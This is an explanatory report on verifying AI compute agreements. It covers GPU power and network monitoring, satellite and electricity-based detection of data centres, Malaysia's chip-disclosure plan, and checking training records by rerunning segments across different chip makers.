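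The probe would fit another maker's power cables, but the classifier might not work on that maker's chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from the same type of H200. One version labelled all prompt reading, the first stage of serving, as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one run of hidden training. Using a different program and different recording settings was enough to cause these errors, even without a change of chip.

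Kimpson therefore tested a check that needs no examples of training. The inspector records the chip doing each kind of work the operator has declared, which in this test was reading prompts, writing replies and sitting idle. Software then flags anything that looks different. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

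That false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it is based on a single alarm, but it would be far too high for a large site. With a separate monitor on each of 10,000 chips, it would mean more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, so a physics simulation that the operator forgot to list would trigger one.

This check avoids the problem of moving a classifier from one maker's chips to another's, because the reference recordings come from the monitored chip itself. But the inspector has to do more work on site. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the check flagged every window of prompt reading. With a short reference from a single day, it flagged 29% of normal reply writing on other days. The inspector also has to make sure the operator does only the declared work during the recording, since a contaminated reference can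 make the check miss training without any sign of a fault.

A meter on a rack or building could cover many chips at once. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of power readings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. A longer average smooths away the rhythm:

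share of the power swing that remains = |sin(π × f × t)| ÷ (π × f × t)

Here f is the number of training steps per second and t is the averaging time in seconds. At one step per second, a half-second average keeps 64% of the swing and a one-second average removes it. An electricity meter that records one figure every 15 minutes would not show the swing.

The rhythm also drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down. The team's software divided each recording into 16-second pieces, found the strongest rhythms in each and followed the one that changed gradually. It detected nearly every run despite the drift. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of runs without drift but only 59% of runs with a small amount of drift.

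The rhythm should appear with any maker's accelerators, and in clusters that mix them, because the chips always have to wait for one another's gradients. Its speed varies, however, and honest runs may fall outside the range that the software searched, which was 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For a 400-billion-parameter model with 16 million tokens per step, on 16,000 H100s at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed:

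time per step = 6 × 400 billion × 16 million ÷ (16,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 6 seconds

That is about 0.17 steps per second. An inspector could search for slower rhythms, but would need to analyse longer pieces of each recording.

In these simulations, the most effective method of disguising the rhythm escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In separate small-scale training tests, the disguise increased the computing power needed by 93% to 267%. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms, and large batteries could smooth out the power swings. Data-centre operators already have a legitimate reason to smooth them, because sudden swings strain the electricity grid. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre.

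### Why power doesn't reveal the amount of computing

If an agreement limits the number of operations rather than banning training, an inspector might want to calculate operations from electricity use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) showed that this works poorly. On Nvidia A100s, one operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the values the chip multiplied. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power between 1.8 × 10^17 and 4.6 × 10^18 operations.

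The team calculated how much hidden work could fit within this uncertainty when the operator had declared work with 16-bit numbers. In the worst case, even a perfect power meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. This is an upper limit, and the most the team managed to fit into a realistic schedule was 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% if inspectors could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions and other restrictions applied.

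Another maker's chip would have its own range of energy per operation, so engineers would have to repeat these measurements for each accelerator family.

### Six layers of verification

Power measurements are therefore more useful alongside other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways for countries to check each other's use of thousands of AI chips.

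| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Log traces of the chip's work for confidential analysis | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chip |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
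| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies between staff members' accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Gather evidence from people, networks and signals | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering work the same way whoever made the chips, and countries could start using them soon. Security features built into chips depend most on the chipmakers. Sensors and taps depend on them less, and inspectors could add some versions to existing chips.

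Baker and colleagues thought that each layer could verify compliance alone if fully developed, but the later findings on power suggest that the sensor layer depends heavily on also checking the declared work. Sensors and taps both fail if the operator can tamper with equipment on the site.

### Network taps and the low-trust design

The gradients that would identify training travel over a cluster's internal network, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that nobody can see them from outside. Network taps therefore work only in declared clusters, which inspectors can enter.

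A 2026 working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes how rival governments might use taps without trusting each other's chips:

1. A tap on the network turns the passing data into hashes and gives the inspector only those, with a signature.
2. The operator stores the data and lists what each part of it was, such as the answer to a particular request.
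3. Later, the inspector picks some periods at random.
4. The operator loads the data from those periods into computers with no outside connection. They check it against the hashes and release only an answer that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work was training.

The operator can't change the data afterwards, because it would no longer match the hashes. Random checks also catch repeated cheating quickly. If 1% of the periods contained violations, checking 500 periods at random would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one violation.

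The design examines the work itself instead of recognising it from a pattern, so a new compiler or kernel wouldn't cause the errors it might cause in a classifier. The taps need physical protection, and the draft assumes that cameras, sensors or guards continuously monitor the cabling and everyone who enters. It also requires a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch came from cheating or an ordinary fault.

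Where inspectors need to tap the network depends on the chip maker. Nvidia's largest common unit joins 72 chips by NVLink, and traffic between units goes over an ordinary network. At 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, 72 Blackwell chips would need more than two years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would have to use several units and send gradients over the ordinary network, where inspectors could tap them. One of Google's 9,216-chip TPU pods could reach the threshold in about a week without sending any gradients over the ordinary network, so inspectors would have to tap the links inside the pod.

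### Recalibrating for each maker

| Evidence | What stays the same | What inspectors must adapt for each accelerator family |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's own readings | Training keeps chips busy and fills memory | Names, meaning and availability of counters |
| Current to one chip | Forward pass, backward pass and update | Pattern of each phase, which changes with the kernels |
| Power of a whole cluster | Chips wait for one another at every step | Depth and speed of the power swings |
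| Network traffic | Chips exchange gradients | Link protocols, communication libraries and tap positions |

Multiplying all the power readings by one number wouldn't be enough. *CARB* (2026) compared the energy that image-recognition models used on two Nvidia cards and found roughly this relationship:

energy on the RTX 3080 = 1.61 × energy on the RTX 5090 + 52.8

A task that used 50 units of energy on the newer card would use about 133 on the older one, or 2.7 times as much. A task that used 500 units on the newer card would use only 1.7 times as much on the older one. Memory use differed much less between the two cards, because it depended mainly on the model and the batch size. This suggests memory readings may transfer between chips more easily than power readings, though different makers' software could reserve memory differently.

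Recalibration takes little computing time. Rahman and Tajdari used about 117 GPU-hours for nine models, or 13 hours each, which comes to about $40 per model at $3 an hour. Engineers' time would cost much more. If one engineer on $500,000 a year needed three months to adapt and test the software, each new accelerator family would cost about $125,000. The signature check would also need more recordings whenever the operator declared a new kind of work. Kimpson hasn't shown whether recordings from one chip would serve for thousands of others of the same type.

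### Equipment, inspectors and development

The low-trust draft sets a cost target of less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, those limits are $25 million and $2.5 million. The table uses an assumed price of $2,000 for a probe or meter together with its recorder.

| Arrangement | Number of sensors | Cost | Share of chip price |
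|---|---|---|---|
| One for each chip | 10,000 | $20 million | 8% |
| One for each eight-chip server | 1,250 | $2.5 million | 1% |
| One for every 64 chips | 157 | $314,000 | 0.1% |

Sharing sensors saves the most money, but Kimpson tested only one probe on one GPU. Network taps may cost more because they have to process data at full network speed. In a typical H100 server, each chip has its own 400-gigabit-per-second network connection. If every connection had a tap, each tap would have to cost less than $2,500 to meet the 10% limit and less than $250 to meet the 1% limit.

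Keeping two inspectors on site at all times would take about ten people. At $150,000 each, they would cost $1.5 million a year, or 0.6% of the price of the chips. A site with 1,000 chips would need almost as many inspectors, so their annual cost would be close to 6% of the price of its chips.

Designing and testing the taps, the secure facilities for checking data and the tamper-proof enclosures would be a one-off cost. If that took 20 engineers two years at $500,000 a year each, it would cost $20 million, or $20 per chip across a million chips. Ansari rated workload classification as deployable now where the operator cooperates, but as needing more engineering where the operator might cheat.

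## Finding data centres from satellite images and power use

Inspectors can check a cluster with power sensors and network taps only after they know it exists. To find undeclared clusters, a government has to look for the buildings. Large data centres are hard to hide because their chips turn megawatts of electricity into heat that has to escape outdoors. Epoch AI uses this heat to find and measure AI data centres. On 3 December 2026, its public database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

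### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

Epoch AI usually learns about a site from news, company announcements, social media or other databases, which sometimes give only a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the data centres because the buildings resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

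Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, usually rectangular units with fans on top
- rows of backup generators
- a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid

Permits and company documents give details that images can't, such as the owner and the number of planned buildings. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists their number and the capacity of each. Operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site, so total generator capacity roughly indicates the site's peak power. This is becoming less reliable at the largest sites, where backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power.

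Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. To count the fans, Epoch AI buys commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. It then estimates the IT power, meaning the electricity that the servers and network equipment can draw:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model put their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the water flow stated in a permit.

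Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Independent evidence helps catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

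### Why a 10 MW building could hold very different amounts of computing power

Neither the images nor the permits depend on who made the chips, because every accelerator gives off heat. Moving a program to another maker's chips doesn't change the building either. Finding large sites therefore passes both the maker test and the program test, but estimating their computing power requires knowing the type of chip:

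number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server, the network and other IT equipment. Epoch AI uses it for most makers' chips but calculates Nvidia's server overhead from data sheets. For simplicity, the table uses 1.74 for both chips, with an assumed training speed of 40% of each chip's rated 8-bit speed.

| A site with 10 MW of IT power | Filled with Nvidia H100s | Filled with Nvidia B200s |
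|---|---|---|
| Rated power per chip | 700 watts | 1,000 watts |
| Number of chips | 8,200 | 5,700 |
| H100-equivalents | 8,200 | 13,100 |
| Time to do 10^25 operations | 18 days | 11 days |

The two sites could have the same cooling equipment and substation, yet one would have 60% more computing power. That difference is larger than the error in most of Epoch AI's power estimates.

When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from its estimates of what each company owned at the time, assuming that chips start running about three months after they are sold. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of TPU. For a Microsoft site that was running by mid-2025, it assumes B200s. This method wouldn't help much with a secret site, because investigators might not know the owner.

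Assumptions about chips also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven. These rates imply that computing power per megawatt at the record sites has grown about 40% a year. At one site, Epoch AI expects the first three buildings to provide 199,000 H100-equivalents from 237 MW. A fourth building, due in 2028, would add 304,000 from 79 MW.

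### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026, Epoch AI compared Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The two sites show how much the type of chip matters when chips come from different makers.

The images of Horinger helped establish which buildings were in use. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the evidence included water vapour above the towers, cars parked outside one building, and coloured streaks on the cooling fans, which appear when the blades are turning. By 18 August, three buildings were operating.

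| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 480 | 1,180 | 41% |

An analyst who assumed that Horinger contained the same chips as Colossus 2 would have estimated its capacity at about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times too high. That gap matches the difference in the chips' efficiency. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites a SemiAnalysis finding that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's.

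Epoch AI estimated that Horinger contained about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, based on Huawei's chip sales and the usual delay before installation. It had better evidence for the site's power capacity. Xataka reported that cooling equipment on four buildings, including one not yet in use, had a capacity of 286 MW. This is between the capacities of the backup generators (230 MW) and the substation (304 MW). None of these figures could show whether Epoch AI had the chip type wrong.

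The comparison also depends on when Epoch AI measured Colossus 2. Another set of its figures gives Colossus 2 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW, which would reduce Horinger's share of the computing power to 5.5% but barely change Colossus 2's computing power per megawatt.

Epoch AI knows less about the rest of China. Only three of the 86 sites in its database were Chinese when Globaia's *The Build-out* used the data. Globaia attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to a lack of data centres there.

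### Detection below 10 MW

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small an AI data centre must be before outsiders struggle to find it. They concluded that satellites could reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody was trying to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Why it does or doesn't stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
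| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

The smallest of these sites would fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

The 10 MW figure rests partly on a very small test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so we can't tell from the test where in that range detection starts to fail. The argument from cooling equipment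 is stronger, because cooling towers only make economic sense above about 5 to 10 MW.

Some large sites are also hard to recognise. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Satellite images therefore show less about some of Amazon's buildings than about other companies'. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

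Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw a high and steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Only some of them contain AI chips. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also use power steadily, so a utility could use the records only to list candidates. An operator with its own generators wouldn't appear in the utility's records.

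Sales and ownership records cover far more chips than satellite images do. In the data Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch AI had traced 78% of chips to an owner but located only 15%. They thought further work could probably identify the owners of most of the other 22%, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The 15% isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's estimate of 46%. The 15% is a share of chips and comes from earlier data, while the 46% is a share of computing power, which gives more weight to new and fast chips. Epoch AI has also added sites since then.

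A government that wanted to hide a cluster could put it underground or inside a factory with its own cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they judged a 100,000-chip site difficult to conceal. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from underground fans and compressors, but they have to be nearby, so they are useful only for confirming suspicions about a particular site.

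### Training across distant sites

A developer could also avoid building a large site by spreading a training run over several small ones, but the sites would have to exchange gradients. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, this exchange amounts to 800 gigabytes about every six seconds, or more than 1,000 gigabits per second, which is far too much for an ordinary internet connection.

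Low-communication training reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then exchange and average the changes they have made. If they did this every 500 steps, each site would have to send:

800 gigabytes ÷ (500 × 6 seconds) ≈ 0.27 gigabytes per second ≈ 2 gigabits per second

A commercial fibre connection can carry that much data. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the developer may need more computing power to get an equally good model.

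Ten 1 MW sites filled with B200s would together have the same 13,100 H100-equivalents as the 10 MW site described above. They could do 10^25 operations in 11 days. Even if drift wasted half the work, matching a 10^25-operation run would take 22 days. Each site would have cooling equipment like a hospital's.

Using more sites does give investigators more chances to find one:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − chance of finding each)^number of sites

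If investigators have a 10% chance of finding each of the ten sites, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one. But they would probably have found only a tenth of the computing power, and a satellite image wouldn't show that the site was working with nine others. US law counts the computing power of linked data centres together, but an enforcer would have to discover the link from network traffic, company records or a member of staff.

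*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could combine for a large run, and that anyone breaking an international ban would probably train this way. It therefore recommended tracking chips from the factory in preference to searching for secret buildings. That advice relied partly on expected advances in distributed training. If the technique remains inefficient for the largest models, the biggest runs will still need big sites, and satellites will be more useful.

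### Malaysia's plan to compare chips with electricity

Malaysia intends to require companies planning data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use, information that satellites can't provide. The companies would also have to disclose the operator and the location, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 12 November 2026, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that operators would name their largest customers and that the government would monitor sites throughout their working lives.

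The power figures are meant to expose companies that import chips legally and then ship them abroad. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s, the IT equipment should draw about 12 MW when all the chips are busy, by Epoch AI's formula. If the meter shows only 6 MW, half the chips may have been removed, or they may be idle or still in their boxes. Tom's Hardware pointed out that power use varies with the workload and the rest of the equipment, so a reliable count would need a physical inventory or a way to track individual chips.

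The plan has a larger gap if a data centre uses chips from several makers. Johari later said operators would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. That presumably excludes Huawei's Ascends, though US officials have suggested their rules may cover some of them. An operator could ship 5,000 of its H100s to China and replace them with Ascends. At Horinger, each Ascend accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power, so about 4,000 of them would make up the missing 6 MW. The electricity bill would then match the declared imports even though half the Nvidia chips were gone.

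An inspector who counted the H100s would notice the switch. Johari didn't say whether the law would provide for inspections or require operators to disclose their chips' models and serial numbers. The government expects to introduce the data-centre bill in Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times. The trade ministry has no details of the operators' customers in China. An analyst at MBSB Research said operators who provide only the building and the power may not know who uses the chips.

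Malaysia also plans to make data centres pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve. An operator that reserved 100 MW and used only 50 MW would pay for the full 100 MW. This would make it more expensive to reserve power for chips that the operator has secretly sent elsewhere.

### What the search would cost

Monitoring large sites with satellite images is cheap compared with building them. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $380 million for a 10 MW site. The Horinger site cost an estimated $6.4 billion, and Epoch AI's page on it uses seven high-resolution images. If each image cost $1,000, all seven would have cost $7,000.

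At that assumed price, monthly images of 1,325 sites would cost about $16 million a year. That is the upper estimate of the number of data centres above 10 MW. Twenty analysts at $150,000 each would add $3 million, bringing the total to about $19 million a year, or 5% of the cost of building one 10 MW AI site.

Smaller sites would be much more expensive to check, because images alone aren't enough to tell what is inside. Visiting 30,000 data centres once, at $5,000 a visit, would cost $150 million. These visits would cover only known data centres, so they could miss a cluster hidden in a building that nobody had listed as one.

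### Why capacity doesn't reveal the size of a training run

Even a perfect estimate of a site's computing power gives only an upper limit on how much training a developer could have done there. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

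Anthropic uses sites that could do that much work in days. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, built for Anthropic, has 818,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of the rated speed:

time for 10^26 operations = 10^26 ÷ (818,000 × 7.9 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 43 hours

An observer who assumed that the whole site had spent three months training one model would estimate about 5 × 10^27 operations, at least 50 times what it took to train most of the 2026 models. Capacity not used to train that model may be doing other work or sitting idle.

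A regulator might wrongly dismiss a 10 MW site as too small to matter, although it could perform enough operations to reach the EU's threshold in less than three weeks. To find out how many operations were used to train a particular model, the regulator would need the developer's training records and a way to check them.

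## Checking training data and records by repeating part of a run

A developer's records could show how many operations and what data went into training a model, but the developer writes those records and could falsify them. A regulator can test them by repeating short stretches of the training run, because the same starting model, code and data should give almost the same result.

### How the check works

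Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a monitoring system around this idea. It has six steps:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip pauses the work and computes a hash of the model parameters in the chip's memory. It stores the hash where the developer can't change it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run. This contains the code and settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The developer gives the regulator only hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one version without revealing the contents.
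3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run it came from.
5. The verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one and compares the result with the later one.
6. If the results match closely enough, the verifier uses the transcript to check the rule, such as a limit on operations or a ban on certain data.

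The rerun would use a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the regulator never takes away the developer's data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such a cluster "a tall order" between rival governments.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. Shavit calculated that if each chip stored a hash about once every ten days, sampling 771 chips a year from an owner with 100,000 H100s would give an inspector a 90% chance of catching a run of about 2 × 10^25 operations within a month of its end. Covering the whole world at that scale would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. This estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Together they would have 1.5 times the world's total computing power at the end of 2025.

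Storing the hashes would require chip makers to write and sign the firmware. Checking a transcript doesn't require a maker's key, so a regulator could start by checking the runs that developers declare.

### Testing whether a model saw the declared data

Repeating training is expensive, so a verifier can do it for only a few segments. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a cheaper test that covers the whole run. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen:

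memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the training text

The verifier measures how much the model has memorised a sample of the declared data, using the checkpoints just before and just after the model supposedly trained on it. If the record is true, memorisation jumps between those checkpoints and then slowly fades.

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each block of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. They found the same pattern in Pythia, another group's family of open models, and it was clearer in the larger ones. The new tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the training when run on a 1% sample of the data.

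They then tried several ways of falsifying the record.

| False record | Result of the memorisation test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two separate runs | Memory of earlier data stops abruptly | Sudden jump in the parameters |
| Inventing checkpoints by blending two real ones | The usual peaks are missing | Repeating the segment |
| Claiming data the model never saw | Detects even small omissions | Repeating the segment |
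| Hiding extra data in one block | No difference | Unusually large change in the parameters; repeating the segment |

A developer might also look for a second, innocent-looking dataset that would produce the same model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the run's random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one character in the dataset changes the seed, so the new order would no longer match the checkpoints.

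The method can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, which may be enough to plant a backdoor in the model. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its training examples as it goes, because the developer can't commit to data that doesn't exist yet. This is a serious gap, since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train models for reasoning and long tasks.

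The memorisation test should work well with mixed hardware because it compares average errors over many examples, and rounding differences between chips are tiny relative to those errors. A verifier could run the checkpoints on any maker's chips that have enough memory.

### Newer checks and cryptographic proofs

Statistics from a training run can't replace repeating part of it. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested networks of up to 500,000 parameters and found that gradient statistics exposed strong tampering but not an invented run that copied genuine statistics. Repeating random segments did expose the invented run. The whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier first trained a reference model. Repeating the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

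In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted three false records. After they sealed the records, the verifier drew ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven it checked and rejected the eighth, where the record falsely claimed that the parameters hadn't changed. The check took 145 seconds, and the training took 363. To check a single step, the verifier has to start from an earlier checkpoint and repeat every step in between.

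Xia and colleagues also tried concentrating the checks on steps with unusual readings. This cut the checking time by 49% or 67% when the cheater changed the size of the updates, but it took 38% longer than purely random checks when the cheater skipped updates. The team used its knowledge of the cheating to decide how many steps to check, which a real verifier couldn't do.

A cryptographic proof of training would avoid both the repetition and the need for suitable chips. But computing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program, according to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025). *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a much faster proof, which takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. It is faster because it proves how well the finished model does on test text, so it provides no evidence about how the developer trained the model. Ansari counted proof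 of training among the least mature mechanisms.

### Why two chips get different answers

Repeating a segment on another maker's chips causes a problem even when everyone is honest. Standard 16-bit floating point keeps 11 significant binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which the chip rounds back to 2,048. The order of addition therefore changes the answer:

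(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050

Each entry in the result of the earlier 4,096 × 4,096 matrix multiplication is a sum of 4,096 products. A GPU and a TPU group those products differently when adding them, so their answers can differ in the last digits. Chips usually keep running totals in 32-bit numbers, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them. A new kernel or compiler can also change the order of addition on the same chip.

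Chips differ in other ways too. Some round once when they multiply and add, while others round after each operation. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default. Different makers' random-number generators produce different sequences even with the same seed.

These differences grow because each training step starts from the result of the previous one. As an illustration, suppose every step adds a new difference of one part in 10 million, and existing differences grow by 1% per step:

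difference after n steps = 10^−7 × (1.01^n − 1) ÷ 0.01

| Steps | Difference between the two models |
|---|---|
| 26 | 0.0003% |
| 260 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 21% |

The actual growth rate depends on the model and its settings. Because the difference grows as the repeated run continues, verifiers repeat short segments and start each one from one of the developer's own checkpoints, which resets the difference to zero.

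*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that models trained on three types of Nvidia GPU drifted further apart as training went on, even with the same software, seed and settings for repeatable results. Using chips from different makers would add more sources of difference.

### Accepting small differences

The simplest remedy is to accept a repeated segment if it ends close enough to the recorded checkpoint. This doesn't slow the original training, and in principle the verifier can use any maker's chips. Choi and colleagues measure closeness relative to how far the model moved during the segment:

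relative error = distance between the repeated and recorded results ÷ average distance moved

The verifier has to choose a limit for this error. Honest developers will fail the check if the limit is too low, and dishonest ones can hide changes if it is too high. Researchers have forged records that passed an early version of the segment check. The right limit also depends on which chips the two sides use. With five makers, engineers would have to measure how much honest runs differ for each of ten possible pairs, and repeat the work for new chip generations.

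*TAO* (2025) sets a separate limit for each kind of operation, based on measured differences between accelerators. This leaves less room for cheating than one limit for a whole segment. The method added only about 0.3% to the response time of an 8-billion-parameter model, but this was measured while serving the model, not training it.

### Making every chip add in the same order

Engineers can instead write kernels that add numbers in a fixed order on every chip. Arun and colleagues did this in a library called RepOps, which gives identical results on different hardware. RepOps took 67% longer than standard software to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia A100, and 374% longer on an older T4. They tested it only on Nvidia GPUs and used 32-bit numbers, while developers train large models mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit ones.

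The best test across chip makers so far comes from Gensyn, the company behind RepOps. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 Nvidia H100s and published the data, the code and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and should get exactly the same bits. An average step took the cluster 30 seconds, so a single H100 would need about 24 minutes to repeat it.

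Besides the kernels, the team had to fix the order of the data and the order in which chips combine their gradients, so that one machine can simulate the whole cluster. With six servers, exchanging gradients in this fixed order took 3.5 times as long as with Nvidia's own version.

Training took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as with standard PyTorch, depending on the number of servers. The team used 8-bit whole numbers for much of the arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, training on one server would have taken about 12 times as long as with standard PyTorch. However, the finished 8-bit model predicted text less well than a 16-bit version trained on the same data.

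OPEN-1B shows that exact repetition across makers is possible, but it doesn't cover AMD's GPUs, TPUs, Trainium or Ascend. It seems nobody has published a test that repeats a segment of language-model training from one of these accelerators on another maker's chip.

### Copying the original chip's rounding

Srivastava and colleagues let each chip add in its own order but made the verifier copy the developer's rounding. The developer trains with 64-bit numbers, rounds the results to 32 bits and logs the direction of rounding where another chip might round differently. The verifier follows the log and gets an identical model. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and checking 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The logs for GPT-2 were about 20 megabytes per step, although the verifier needed only around 20 entries.

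The method worked for every pairing of the three Nvidia GPUs. It would be less well suited to large models because it uses 64-bit numbers, which AI accelerators process much more slowly than the shorter formats developers normally use.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how the matrix units in three generations of Nvidia GPUs round and add, and wrote software that reproduces the results exactly on an ordinary processor. The developer doesn't have to change anything. But the software covers only matrix multiplication, and engineers would need to study every other maker's matrix units in the same way.

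### Using the same chips as the developer

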